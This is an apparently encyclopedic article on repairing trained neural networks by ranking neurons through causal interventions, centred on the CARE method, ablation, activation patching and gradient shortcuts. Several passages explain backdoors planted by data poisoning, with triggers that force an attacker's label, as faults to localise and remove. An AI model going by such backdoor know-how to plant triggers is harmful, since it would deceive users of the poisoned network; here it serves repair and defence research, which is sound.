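# Causality-based neural network repair using interventions on neurons

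## Faults, suspicious neurons and the idea of an intervention

Causality-based neural network repair corrects a trained neural network without retraining it. An engineer looks for the few neurons that produce an unwanted behaviour and changes only their weights. To find these neurons, the engineer forces each neuron's output to a chosen value and measures how much the unwanted behaviour changes. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach under this name in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*. Their method, CARE, ranks neurons by their average causal effect and then searches for new weights. The approach draws on older research into finding bugs in ordinary programs and into the statistics of cause and effect.

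### Networks, faults and repairs

A neural network is a chain of layers made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. It passes the result, called its activation on the given input, to the next layer. The first layer holds the input, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for each possible label. The layers in between are called hidden layers. In convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the whole image, and "neuron" can mean either the filter or one of its outputs.

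During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many labelled examples until the network makes few errors on them. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so when the network misbehaves there is no line of code to correct.

A fault is a measurable unwanted behaviour of the trained network. For example, a network that predicts income may be unfair, giving men a favourable prediction more often than women, and the gap between the two rates measures the fault. In one network that Sun and colleagues (2022) trained on census data, the gap was 1.30 percentage points, above the 1-point limit they chose for illustration. Another fault is a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. The network then gives the attacker's chosen label to any input with a particular mark, called the trigger, but labels clean inputs normally. The fault measure is the share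 of triggered inputs given the attacker's label. For a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions, the fault may be advice that breaks a safety rule, measured by the share of inputs on which this happens.

A repair should remove the fault and leave the rest of the network's behaviour alone. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, write this as two conditions on the repaired network f′:

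V(f′) ≤ τ and accuracy(f′) ≥ accuracy(f) − ε

Here f is the original network, V is the fault measure, τ is the largest violation the engineer will accept, and ε is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy on clean data. The 2022 paper on CARE had set a stricter goal. The repaired network must satisfy the property and, among all networks that do so, differ from the original on the fewest inputs. In practice, it too measured this difference by the change in accuracy, which is a weaker test. Two networks that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on up to 20% if their errors fall on different inputs. A repair can therefore preserve the network's accuracy and still change many individual predictions.

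Sun and colleagues object that retraining, the obvious alternative, can be expensive and is not guaranteed to remove the fault. Changing the existing weights directly avoids the expense but requires deciding which weights to change.

### Why repairers look for a few neurons

Even modest networks have too many weights to search at once. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each, fully connected to each other, have a million weights between them. Many repair methods repeatedly propose new weights, run the network on test inputs and score the result. The 2026 paper uses a search algorithm of this kind, which keeps a table of how each pair of weights varies together. The table has a million entries for 1,000 weights and a trillion for a million weights. According to the paper, the search becomes feasible only after the number of weights is reduced. Localization reduces it by choosing which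 neurons, weights or layers a repair may change.

Repairers also hope that a small edit will cause fewer unwanted changes in the network's behavior, because it leaves most of the computation unchanged. This is not guaranteed, since a single neuron can contribute to many predictions.

The strategy assumes that a few neurons contribute enough to a fault to be worth changing, which is far from obvious. Vares and Johnson (2025) point out in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* that a wrong prediction usually results from the network's structure, the input data and the interactions among neurons together, rather than from a single faulty component. The 2022 paper acknowledges that all neurons may collectively produce a wrong decision, but argues that treating all of them as responsible would not help repair the network.

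One simple way to shorten the list is to decide in advance where to look. *FairFLRep* (2025), a paper on repairing unfair networks, describes an earlier method that considers only the last layer's weights to keep the search small. Sun and colleagues reject such a rule because the neurons that cause the problem may be in earlier layers. If so, the engineer needs a score that can compare neurons anywhere in the network.

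### Scoring neurons by correlation

The first scores of this kind came from software testing. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, ran a network on a set of test inputs and counted, for each hidden neuron, how often it was active (above a threshold) when the network was wrong and how often when it was right. One of the formulas they borrowed, the Ochiai score, is

score = a_f / √( F · (a_f + a_s) )

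where F is the number of failures, a_f the number of failures in which the neuron was active, and a_s the number of successes in which it was active. Suppose that a network fails on 100 of 1,000 test inputs. A neuron that is active in all 100 failures and in 44 of the successes scores 100 / √(100 · 144), or about 0.83. A neuron that is active in every failure and in no success scores 1, the maximum.

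Such a score can be misleading because a neuron can be active in every failure without contributing to any. If all the neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its activation has no influence on the output, but this does not lower its score. The score can also be too low. In the example above, a neuron that is active on all 1,000 inputs scores only 0.32, although every failure may depend on it.

Eniser and colleagues went beyond counting by altering correctly classified images to raise the activations of the suspicious neurons. The altered images often fooled the network. This does not establish that the suspicious neurons caused the new errors, because altering an image changes many neurons at once, and any of them could be responsible. Later work explicitly distinguishes activity from causal effect. Sun and colleagues (2026) aim to distinguish "purely active" neurons from those that induce errors.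 *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of language models that reason without writing their steps down, distinguishes information that an observer can read from the activations from information that the network uses to compute its answer.

### Observing a value and setting it

To state the difference exactly, researchers use a structural causal model. Such a model has four parts:

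- external variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- a probability distribution over those external values;
- internal variables V, which the model computes;
- for each internal variable, a function that computes it from its direct causes, which may be other internal variables or external ones.

A diagram of the model has an arrow from each cause to the variable it helps to determine.

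A neural network fits this definition easily. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya et al., 2019) shows that every feedforward network (one whose connections run only from earlier layers to later ones) corresponds to a structural causal model. The neurons are the internal variables, the external variables determine the input, and the functions are the layers' computations. Researchers in most sciences have to estimate these functions, but in a network the trained weights and activation functions define them, so anyone with a copy of the network has them.

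An intervention changes one of these functions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x = β) for it. As *External Validity* (2015) explains, the operation deletes the function that normally computes x, puts the constant β in its place and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Let x be a neuron and y the fault measure. There are then two averages that are easy to confuse:

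- E[y | x = β] is the average fault over those runs in which x happened to take the value β.
- E[y | do(x = β)] is the average fault over all runs, after someone has forced x to be β in every one of them.

The two can differ whenever x and y have a common cause, which statisticians call a confounder. Sun and colleagues give the example of a medicine. Age influences both whether a patient takes the medicine and how well the patient recovers. Patients who took it will therefore differ in age from those who did not, and their recovery rates can differ even if the medicine does nothing. Confounding is normal in a neural network because all the neurons of a layer respond to the same input.

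A very small network can show the consequences. Let u be 1 if the input contains a backdoor trigger and 0 otherwise. The trigger switches on two neurons, h1 = u and h2 = u, and the fault measure is y = 2·h1, so h2 is not connected to y. Suppose that one input in ten contains the trigger.

| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the neuron with y | 1 | 1 |
| Ochiai score | 1 | 1 |
| Average y where the neuron is observed at 1 | 2 | 2 |
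| Average y where the neuron is observed at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average y after forcing the neuron to 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Average y after forcing the neuron to 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both neurons correlate perfectly with the fault, and all their observational figures in the table are identical. Forcing h1 to 0 removes the fault, but forcing h2 to 0 leaves y at 2 on every triggered input and the average of y at 0.2.

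Collecting more test inputs would not help, because the two neurons have equal activations in every ordinary run and no statistic computed from their recorded activity can separate them. Comparing only inputs with the same value of u, the usual statistical remedy for a confounder, would not help either, because h1 never varies among those inputs. The informative case has the trigger present but h1 at 0, and someone has to create it because it never occurs by itself.

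The difference matters for repair because changing the weights that feed h1 can remove the fault, whereas changing those that feed h2 cannot. However, adding a connection from h2 to y with a weight of −2 would also bring the fault to zero, because h2 would then cancel h1. So a repair may be able to suppress a fault through a neuron that does not cause it, and the best place for a repair need not be where the fault arises.

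### The same problem in program debugging

Software engineers met this problem before anyone applied suspiciousness scores to neurons. The Ochiai score and its relatives originally ranked the statements of a program, treating a statement as suspicious if it ran often in failed tests and seldom in successful ones. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010), in *Causal inference for statistical fault localization*, instead estimated the causal effect of executing a statement on the occurrence of a failure. They applied a criterion of Pearl's to the program's dependence graph, which records which parts of the program influence which others, to choose the variables to hold constant to remove confounding. In his dissertation, *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization* (2012), Baah concluded that the existing scores find the program elements most associated with failures, not the causes of those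 failures.

Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, describe a real fault in Google's Closure Compiler. A programmer had written "<" instead of "≤" in a condition that controls whether a block of code runs, and two of 6,050 tests failed. The Ochiai score ranked the faulty condition 17th, tied with 23 other variables, including all those inside the block. The correct code inside the block appeared suspicious because the faulty condition determined when it ran. Küçük and colleagues developed a method that adjusts for such influences, and it ranked the faulty condition 5th overall and first among the conditions. When they repeated the analysis for a correct loop condition inside the block without adjusting for the faulty condition, the correct condition's score rose tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01,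 and exceeded the faulty condition's score.

All of this work estimates effects from recorded runs. Küçük and colleagues note that a developer could in principle change a condition's outcome in a debugger, but their data come from ordinary executions, in which other statements determine whether a given statement runs. The accuracy of the estimates therefore depends on the list of confounders, and the estimates fail in cases like h1 and h2, where the confounder leaves no variation to study.

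### What is special about a network

An engineer can set any neuron in a network to an exact value and run the same input again with everything else unchanged, so there is no need to estimate the neuron's effect from recorded runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper otherwise critical of false findings in the study of networks, counts this among the field's advantages over other sciences: "the system is fully accessible, arbitrary interventions are possible". Such interventions are now routine, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, treats manipulating activations as the standard form of causal testing.

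An engineer can run the same input through a network twice, once normally and once with the neuron forced, and the difference in y is the effect of the intervention on that input. A doctor cannot make the same comparison for a patient, because no one can be observed both with and without a medicine at the same moment. Statisticians call this limitation the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they address it by comparing groups of patients, ideally after assigning the treatment at random.

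Hidden common causes do not bias this measurement, because the forced value is the same for every input and nothing earlier in the network can influence it. The engineer does not need to know what the common causes are, or even that a trigger exists, as long as the tested inputs include some that contain the trigger.

Asiaee (2026) stresses in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that fixing the input and the intervention also fixes every activation and the output. Chance therefore enters only through the choice of runs, so the uncertainty is that of an ordinary sample average and standard bounds apply. If the fault measure lies between 0 and 1, about 740 randomly drawn inputs are enough to put the measured average within 0.05 of the true one with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires the engineer to fix the number of runs in advance and not stop early when the result looks good.

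How the measured effect should guide a repair still depends on the value the engineer forces on the neuron, the inputs the engineer averages over, and what the other neurons do. For example, if two neurons can each produce the fault alone, both will appear harmless when the engineer switches them off one at a time, because the remaining one still produces the fault.

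## How the effect of a single neuron is measured

Before measuring a neuron's effect on a fault, an engineer has to choose four things: the value to force on the neuron, the baseline to compare the result with, the inputs to average over and the outcome to record. The effect of setting a neuron x to β is then

effect = E[y | do(x = β)] − baseline

where y is the outcome and E is the average over the chosen inputs. Engineers who choose differently can get different effects for the same neuron without any of them making a mistake.

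Suppose a neuron h outputs 4 on clean inputs and 6 on inputs with a backdoor trigger. One input in ten contains the trigger. The fault measure is y = max(0, h − 5), so the fault depends only on h.

| Value forced on h | Average y, all inputs | Average y, triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal run) | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.2, the neuron's mean | 0 | 0 |
| Its value on a randomly drawn input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
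| Its value on the same input without the trigger | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

Forcing h to values drawn from random inputs leaves the overall average at 0.1, as if h had no effect. One draw in ten comes from a triggered input, so the fault disappears from most triggered inputs and appears on some clean ones. The engineer can detect the effect by averaging over triggered inputs only, or by counting the inputs whose outcome changes (18% of all inputs).

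### Replacing a neuron's activation

An ablation removes the information a neuron carries. Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0, which shows exactly how the network would behave if the engineer deleted the neuron as a repair. However, zero can be an unusual value for the neuron. A neuron that outputs 5 on every input carries no information about the input, but later layers may rely on that constant 5, so zeroing it can do a lot of damage.

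Mean ablation sets the neuron's activation to its average over many inputs, which measures what the network loses when the neuron can no longer respond to individual inputs. For the constant neuron, the measured effect is correctly zero. Resampling ablation replaces the activation with the neuron's value on another, randomly drawn input, so the new value is always one the neuron really produces, although it may come from a very different kind of input.

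*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a network's performance. The replacement deletes information about the current input, and it may also insert false information, called spoofing. With spoofing, the network may treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects how much the network depends on the component.

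To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that best preserves the network's original predictions, a method they call optimal ablation. No other replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from different constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences by choosing the correct one of two names. The components were attention heads, which move information between words, and whole blocks of neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the importance that the common methods assigned to a typical component therefore came from spoofing.

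Such scores measure how much the network's normal predictions depend on a component, so they estimate how much accuracy the network would lose if the component were removed. To measure how much the component contributes to a fault, the engineer has to record a measure of the fault as the outcome instead.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, usually a closely matched one. If a and b are the two inputs and h(b) is the neuron's activation on b, the effect on input a is

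effect = y(a | do(h = h(b))) − y(a)

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) averages this quantity over many pairs and then drops its sign, so a neuron that suppresses a behaviour can rank as high as one that produces it. The sign matters for repair because switching off a neuron that suppresses a fault makes the fault worse.

What the test measures also depends on the direction of the copy. Copying a clean activation into a faulty run tests whether the neuron is necessary for the fault, while copying the faulty activation into a clean run tests whether the neuron is enough to produce it. When two neurons can each produce the fault alone, only the second test detects them.

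### The average causal effect

For a neuron that is either on or off, the average causal effect is the difference E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]. Most neurons take a continuous range of values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues define an effect for each forced value β:

ACE(β) = E[y | do(x = β)] − baseline

The baseline is the average of E[y | do(x = β)] over all values of β between the neuron's lowest and highest values, weighted equally. A neuron whose value makes no difference to y therefore has an effect of zero at every β. In the backdoor example, where h ranges from 4 to 6, the baseline is 0.25. The effect is 0.75 at β = 6 and −0.25 at β = 4.

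In practice, researchers set the neuron to a series of evenly spaced values and fit a polynomial curve to the results. The curve can show effects that a comparison of two values would miss. In a network they trained to tell three iris species apart, small petals favoured one species, medium petals another and large petals the third. An engineer who compared only the smallest and largest petals could wrongly conclude that petal size hardly matters for the species that medium petals favoured.

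Chattopadhyay and colleagues average over the other inputs because the effect measured on a single example depends on their values. If y = a·b, raising a from 2 to 3 changes y by 5 when b is 5 and by 100 when b is 100. Averaging gives a single number for each forced value, but it can hide a large effect that occurs in only a few examples, which is a drawback when the fault is rare.

They defined the measure for input neurons, and Sun and colleagues later applied it to hidden neurons in CARE.

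Running every input through the network for every forced value takes time, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation. Let f be the function that computes y from the input neurons, and let v be the list of their values on one input. Let μ be the list of their means, with β in place of the forced neuron's mean. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates f near μ:

f(v) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)·(v − μ) + ½ (v − μ)ᵀ H (v − μ)

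Here ∇f(μ) holds the first derivatives of f and H the second derivatives, both taken at μ. When the engineer averages over inputs, the middle term vanishes, because deviations from a mean average to zero. What remains is

E[y | do(x = β)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σ H_jk C_jk

where the sum runs over all pairs of input neurons j and k, and C_jk is the covariance of the pair, a measure of how much they vary together. Covariances that involve the forced neuron are zero because its value no longer varies. The engineer thus runs one average input through the network and adds a correction for curvature. On a network with four hidden layers that recognizes handwritten digits, a version that never computes H in full took 0.04 seconds per computation, against 3.04 seconds for the exact calculation.

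The formula uses the ordinary means and covariances of the other neurons, so it assumes that forcing one neuron does not change them. This holds for the pixels of an image and for hidden neurons in the same layer of a feedforward network, since those neurons respond only to earlier layers. It fails in a recurrent network that feeds its outputs back in as later inputs, so there Chattopadhyay and colleagues run every sequence with the value forced and estimate the means and covariances again.

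The approximation describes the inputs only by their means and covariances, so it can miss other effects, most clearly those of rare events. Suppose t is 1 on the one input in ten that contains a trigger and 0 on the rest, and y = max(0, t + x − 1). Forcing x to 0.5 produces a fault of 0.5 on every triggered input, so the true average of y is 0.05. The approximation gives 0 because it is computed at the average input, where t = 0.1 and y is 0 with no curvature.

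The example uses ReLU, a common activation function defined as max(0, z). The derivation assumes smooth activation functions, but ReLU consists of two straight pieces and has no curvature except at the kink between them. If all of a network's hidden layers use ReLU, they therefore add almost nothing to the curvature term, and the approximation is close to the result of a single run on an average input. The iris network used ReLU in all its hidden layers.

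Chattopadhyay and colleagues also defend the approximation by arguing that a directly sampled average would vary a lot when the input has many dimensions. This is not a strong reason for a fault measure between 0 and 1, because about 740 inputs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05, whether the network has ten input neurons or a million. The advantage of the approximation is that it saves computing time.

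### Total, direct and indirect effects

The average causal effect measures how much setting a neuron to a given value changes the output. When a particular input feature causes a fault, a repairer often needs to know how much of that feature's influence passes through the neuron. Causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed for questions such as whether a drug works directly or through a side effect, can measure this.

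Let x now stand for the input feature, let m(x) be the value that the neuron naturally takes, and let y(x, m) be the output when the input is x and someone forces the neuron to m. The neuron is called the mediator. When x changes from 0 to 1,

- total effect = y(1, m(1)) − y(0, m(0))
- direct effect = y(1, m(0)) − y(0, m(0))
- indirect effect = y(0, m(1)) − y(0, m(0))

To measure the direct effect, the engineer changes the input but holds the neuron at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, the engineer keeps the old input but sets the neuron to the value it would have had under the new input. This second procedure is also called activation patching.

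The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. For example, if m = x and y(x, m) = x + m + x·m, the output is 0 when x is 0 and 3 when x is 1, so the total effect is 3. The direct effect is y(1, 0) − y(0, 0) = 1, and the indirect effect is y(0, 1) − y(0, 0) = 1. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction term x·m, which contributes only when the input and the neuron change together.

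The interaction affects how much a repair can achieve. If y measures a fault that occurs when x is 1, holding the neuron at 0 in the faulty run lowers y from 3 to 1. This reduction of 2 is twice the indirect effect, which was measured by patching the faulty value into the clean run. Patching the clean value into the faulty run would have measured the reduction directly.

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) extends the average causal effect to input features that influence one another. It describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is true only if the two do not interact.

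Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used mediation to look for the source of gender bias in language models. They gave a model an unfinished sentence, such as "The nurse said that", and divided the probability that the next word was "he" by the probability that it was "she". In their example, these probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They defined an effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

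A neuron's indirect effect is measured by keeping "nurse" in the sentence but giving the neuron the activation it had for "man". The experiment combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences. The average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in an untrained copy with random weights, so the gender bias came from training.

Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual effects, then changed them in increasingly large groups. Changing the top 4% matched the effect of changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings (the model's initial representation of each word) and the first hidden layer. Similarly, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of changing all the heads. This supports the assumption behind repair that a small group of neurons can account for a large share of a behaviour.

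The individual neuron scores added up to far less than the neurons' joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the scores summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. In the largest version of GPT-2, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. For attention heads, the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect in every model. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons reinforce one another.

The choice of outcome may explain part of this gap, because effects on a ratio can compound. If each of 500 neurons raises the ratio by 1% regardless of the others, their separate effects sum to 500%, but together they multiply the ratio by about 145. On a logarithmic scale, the separate effects would add up to the joint effect. Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to other outcome measures, including a plain difference in probabilities, so compounding is probably not the whole explanation.

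### States the network never produces

An intervention may put the network into an internal state that no real input produces. Suppose two neurons a and b are always equal and a later neuron computes max(0, a − b). In ordinary runs, the later neuron is always 0. If an engineer sets b to 0 while a is 1, the later neuron outputs 1 and may cause a fault. The engineer would then conclude that b prevents this fault, even though no real input could trigger it.

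Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that it is hard to avoid creating states that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One input produces the activations (r, 0) and another produces (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each value is natural on its own. The same happens with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, provided the engineer tries enough pairs of inputs. Using only values that a neuron really produces is therefore not enough to prevent unnatural states.

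In tests on real models, three widely used intervention methods each produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ from one another.

The difference is harmless if it does not affect later layers, and Grant and colleagues note that it does not by itself invalidate a result. But it can activate a hidden pathway. They constructed a small ReLU network that sorts inputs into two classes, and shifted inputs of class B by the average difference between the classes. The network then assigned them to class A, as expected. For one of the two class B inputs, the change came entirely from a neuron that is inactive on every natural input. The experiment therefore appeared to confirm how the network recognizes class A, although the network never uses that pathway on natural inputs.

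The same authors reduced the problem by training the intervention to keep its altered activations close to natural ones. In a synthetic task, this cut the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. The approach suits methods that learn which direction in a layer to alter, but it does not help an engineer who forces one neuron to a fixed value. They also point out that a hidden pathway can still be active when the distance is smaller.

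Intervening on a neuron can put the network in an unnatural state, and how much this matters for repair depends on the purpose of the measurement. An engineer who wants to know why the original network fails should distrust effects that arise only in such states. But if the engineer intends to delete the neuron, the effect of setting it to zero is the relevant one, even if the resulting states are unnatural, because deletion will make them permanent.

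### The gradient shortcut

Measuring effects one at a time takes a lot of computation because each neuron needs its own set of runs. Testing 10,000 neurons at 10 forced values each on 740 inputs takes 74 million runs. In large language models, even a single input requires too many runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each activation would need its own run.

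Attribution patching avoids this with a gradient. One backward pass through a network, the calculation that training also uses, gives the slope of the outcome with respect to every activation at once. The engineer multiplies each slope by the change that patching would make:

estimated effect = (h(b) − h(a)) × slope of y with respect to h, at input a

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass then give an estimate for every neuron on that pair of inputs.

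The estimate is exact if the outcome is a linear function of the neuron's value. In the backdoor example, the function y = max(0, h − 5) is not linear, and the estimate is wrong in both directions. Patching the clean value 4 into a triggered run changes y by −1, but the slope at h = 6 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (4 − 6) = −2. Patching the triggered value 6 into a clean run changes y by +1, but the slope at h = 4 is 0, so the estimate is 0 and an engineer relying on it would miss the only neuron responsible for the fault.

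Kramár and colleagues found misses of this kind and others caused by cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the outcome by 10 along one path and lowers it by 9 along another, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the second path by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues developed corrections for both, but they still recommend using the shortcut only to narrow down the neurons, then checking the top-ranked ones with real patching.

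The errors in these estimates are often large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and measured effects for the connections between a model's components. It reports a weak relation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested fourteen combinations of model and task, mostly on attention heads. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the combination. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate.

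Most of the error, according to Zhang and Wang, comes from curvature in the rest of the network. For a single neuron it is roughly

error ≈ ½ · δ² · y″

where δ is the change in the activation and y″ is the second derivative of the outcome with respect to it. The error therefore grows with the square of the change. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature that mattered (a correlation of 0.04), so an engineer cannot spot unreliable estimates by inspecting the neuron alone.

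Adding the curvature term to the estimate reduced the error in most cases. When Zhang and Wang applied the correction in five small steps, the error for GPT-2 on the name-completion task fell from 18% to 3%. The error fell much less on recalling facts, from 69% to 64% in one model. The correction also depends on smooth activation functions, which these language models have but ReLU classifiers do not.

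Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that attribution patching tends to misestimate a component's effect in the same direction from one text to the next, so averaging over more texts does not remove the error. Because the error is consistent, one can learn each component's typical error from a few texts and subtract it from the estimates for the rest. On a fact-completion task, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%.

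A gradient is the effect of a very small intervention on one particular input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that if an engineer raises an input neuron by a tiny amount ε, divides the change in the output by ε and lets ε shrink towards zero, the result is the gradient. A gradient taken through the network itself therefore does not rely on statistical correlations, although Sun and colleagues reject gradient-based localization on the grounds that it does. In the earlier example with y = 2·h1, where h1 and h2 were always equal, the gradient is 2 for h1 and 0 for h2, whereas any correlational score would be the same for both.

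"Causal" localization therefore often differs from "gradient-based" localization in using large interventions rather than small ones. Which is more informative depends on the repair. A gradient predicts the effect of adjusting a neuron slightly well, but its prediction can be badly wrong for switching the neuron off.

### How stable the scores are

An effect varies from one input to the next, even when it is measured exactly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every connection between components in GPT-2 small on many inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, and for gradient estimates of the same effects it often exceeded the mean.

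Unlike this spread, the uncertainty of the average shrinks as the engineer adds inputs. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent inputs gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is precise enough to distinguish a strong neuron from a weak one, but not to rank neurons whose effects are nearly equal.

Problems arise when a method uses the scores to select components. Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing inputs at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. For each dataset, they used a refined form of the gradient estimates to select the connections that seemed responsible for a behaviour. Across three models and three tasks, any two selections shared on average 56% of their combined connections. If the selections are of equal size, each shares about 72% of its connections with the other. Fresh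 datasets from the same source gave a higher overlap of 79%.

The engineer's choices had a larger influence. In one model, switching from mean ablation to patching and from summing the scores to taking their median left only a 9% overlap between the two sets of results.

These figures concern connections in language models and come mostly from gradient estimates, so they do not show how stable a ranking of neurons by exact effects would be in a small classifier. Any method that repairs only the highest-ranked neurons can still be unstable near its cut-off, where small differences decide which neurons it includes. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the selection on at least 100 bootstrap samples and, as a tentative standard, call it stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80%. Once the engineer has stored each neuron's exact effect on each input, drawing new samples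 and ranking the neurons again requires no further runs of the network.

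## CARE: ranking neurons by average causal effect and searching for new weights

Sun and colleagues presented CARE at the International Conference on Software Engineering in May 2022. Several later methods kept its separate ranking and search steps.

### The algorithm

CARE needs a trained network, a property that the network should satisfy and a way to sample inputs. It then takes five steps:

1. Verify the property, and stop if the network already satisfies it.
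2. For each hidden neuron x, force x to a value β, run the network on sampled inputs and average the fault measure y. This average, E[y | do(x = β)], is the neuron's score.
3. Sort the neurons by score and keep the top 10% as candidates.
4. Search for new weights for the candidates and leave all other weights alone.
5. Check the new network's accuracy and verify the property again. Report a failure if accuracy has fallen by more than 3 percentage points or the network still violates the property.

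CARE measures the fault differently in steps 2 and 4:

| Fault | y, for ranking the neurons | Unwanted behaviour, for searching the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | Difference in the favourable label's score between two inputs that differ only in the protected feature, such as gender | Share of such pairs that receive different predictions |
| Backdoor | Score of the attacker's target label | Share of triggered inputs that receive the target label |
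| Safety violation | Score of the desired output | Share of sampled inputs that violate the property |

The ranking measures use the network's numerical scores, which can reveal an effect too small to change any prediction. In the safety row, y is the score of the output the engineer wants, so a high y is good in that row but bad in the other two.

The fairness property that CARE verifies limits the gap in predictions between groups, such as men and women, but the search compares pairs of people who are identical except for their group. If all other features are independent of gender, the gap between men and women cannot exceed the share of pairs with different predictions, so reducing that share also limits the gap.

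Sun and colleagues assumed that input features were independent when they sampled inputs for their fairness tests. In a real population, gender may be correlated with occupation or working hours, so a network can treat otherwise identical men and women alike and still favour men as a group. The fairness figures for CARE therefore apply to an artificial population, and the gap between men and women among real applicants could differ.

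### Searching for new weights

The search uses particle swarm optimization, a method inspired by flocks of birds and schools of fish. Each particle is one complete proposal for the candidates' weights. The particles move through the space of possible weights, and each is drawn towards the best proposal it has found itself and the best that any particle has found. In each round, particle i updates its velocity v_i and then its position x_i:

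v_i ← ω·v_i + R(0, c₁)·(p_i − x_i) + R(0, c₂)·(p_g − x_i)

x_i ← x_i + v_i

Here p_i is the particle's own best position so far, p_g is the swarm's best position so far, and R(0, c) is a random number between 0 and c. The constant ω determines how much of its previous velocity a particle keeps. Sun and colleagues used 20 particles, with ω = 0.8 and c₁ = c₂ = 0.41. They allowed up to 100 rounds but stopped earlier if the network satisfied the property or if 10 rounds in a row brought no improvement.

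The best position is the one with the lowest value of

fitness = (1 − α)·(unwanted behaviour) + α·(1 − accuracy)

The engineer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, to set the importance of accuracy. At α = 0.8, losing one percentage point of accuracy is as bad as four extra points of unwanted behaviour.

The method needs only the fitness value, not its gradient, so it suits measures such as the share of unfair pairs, which jump when a prediction changes and otherwise stay constant.

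According to the paper, every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. But then x_i, p_i and p_g would all be equal, both differences in the update would be zero, and no particle would ever move. The implementation must spread the particles out in some way the paper does not describe.

### An example: an income classifier

The paper's example for every step is the census network with a gap of 1.30 percentage points between men and women, which exceeds the limit of 1 point. The network has five hidden layers and predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

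CARE scored all the hidden neurons in 120 seconds, using 12,400 samples. The network has 139 neurons, including 13 inputs and 2 outputs, which leaves 124 hidden neurons and 100 samples for each. For a measure between 0 and 1, an average over 100 samples is guaranteed only to be within about 0.14 of the true value, with 95% confidence. The error is probably much smaller when y is close to 0 on most inputs, but small differences between neurons could still be due to chance.

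A few neurons scored much higher than the rest, including the 11th in the third hidden layer and the 3rd in the fifth. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign that changing a few neurons could be enough, and they selected 13, or 10% of the total. The 13 neurons in their chart of the scores come from all five hidden layers, with eight from the first two, so changing only the last layer would have excluded most of them.

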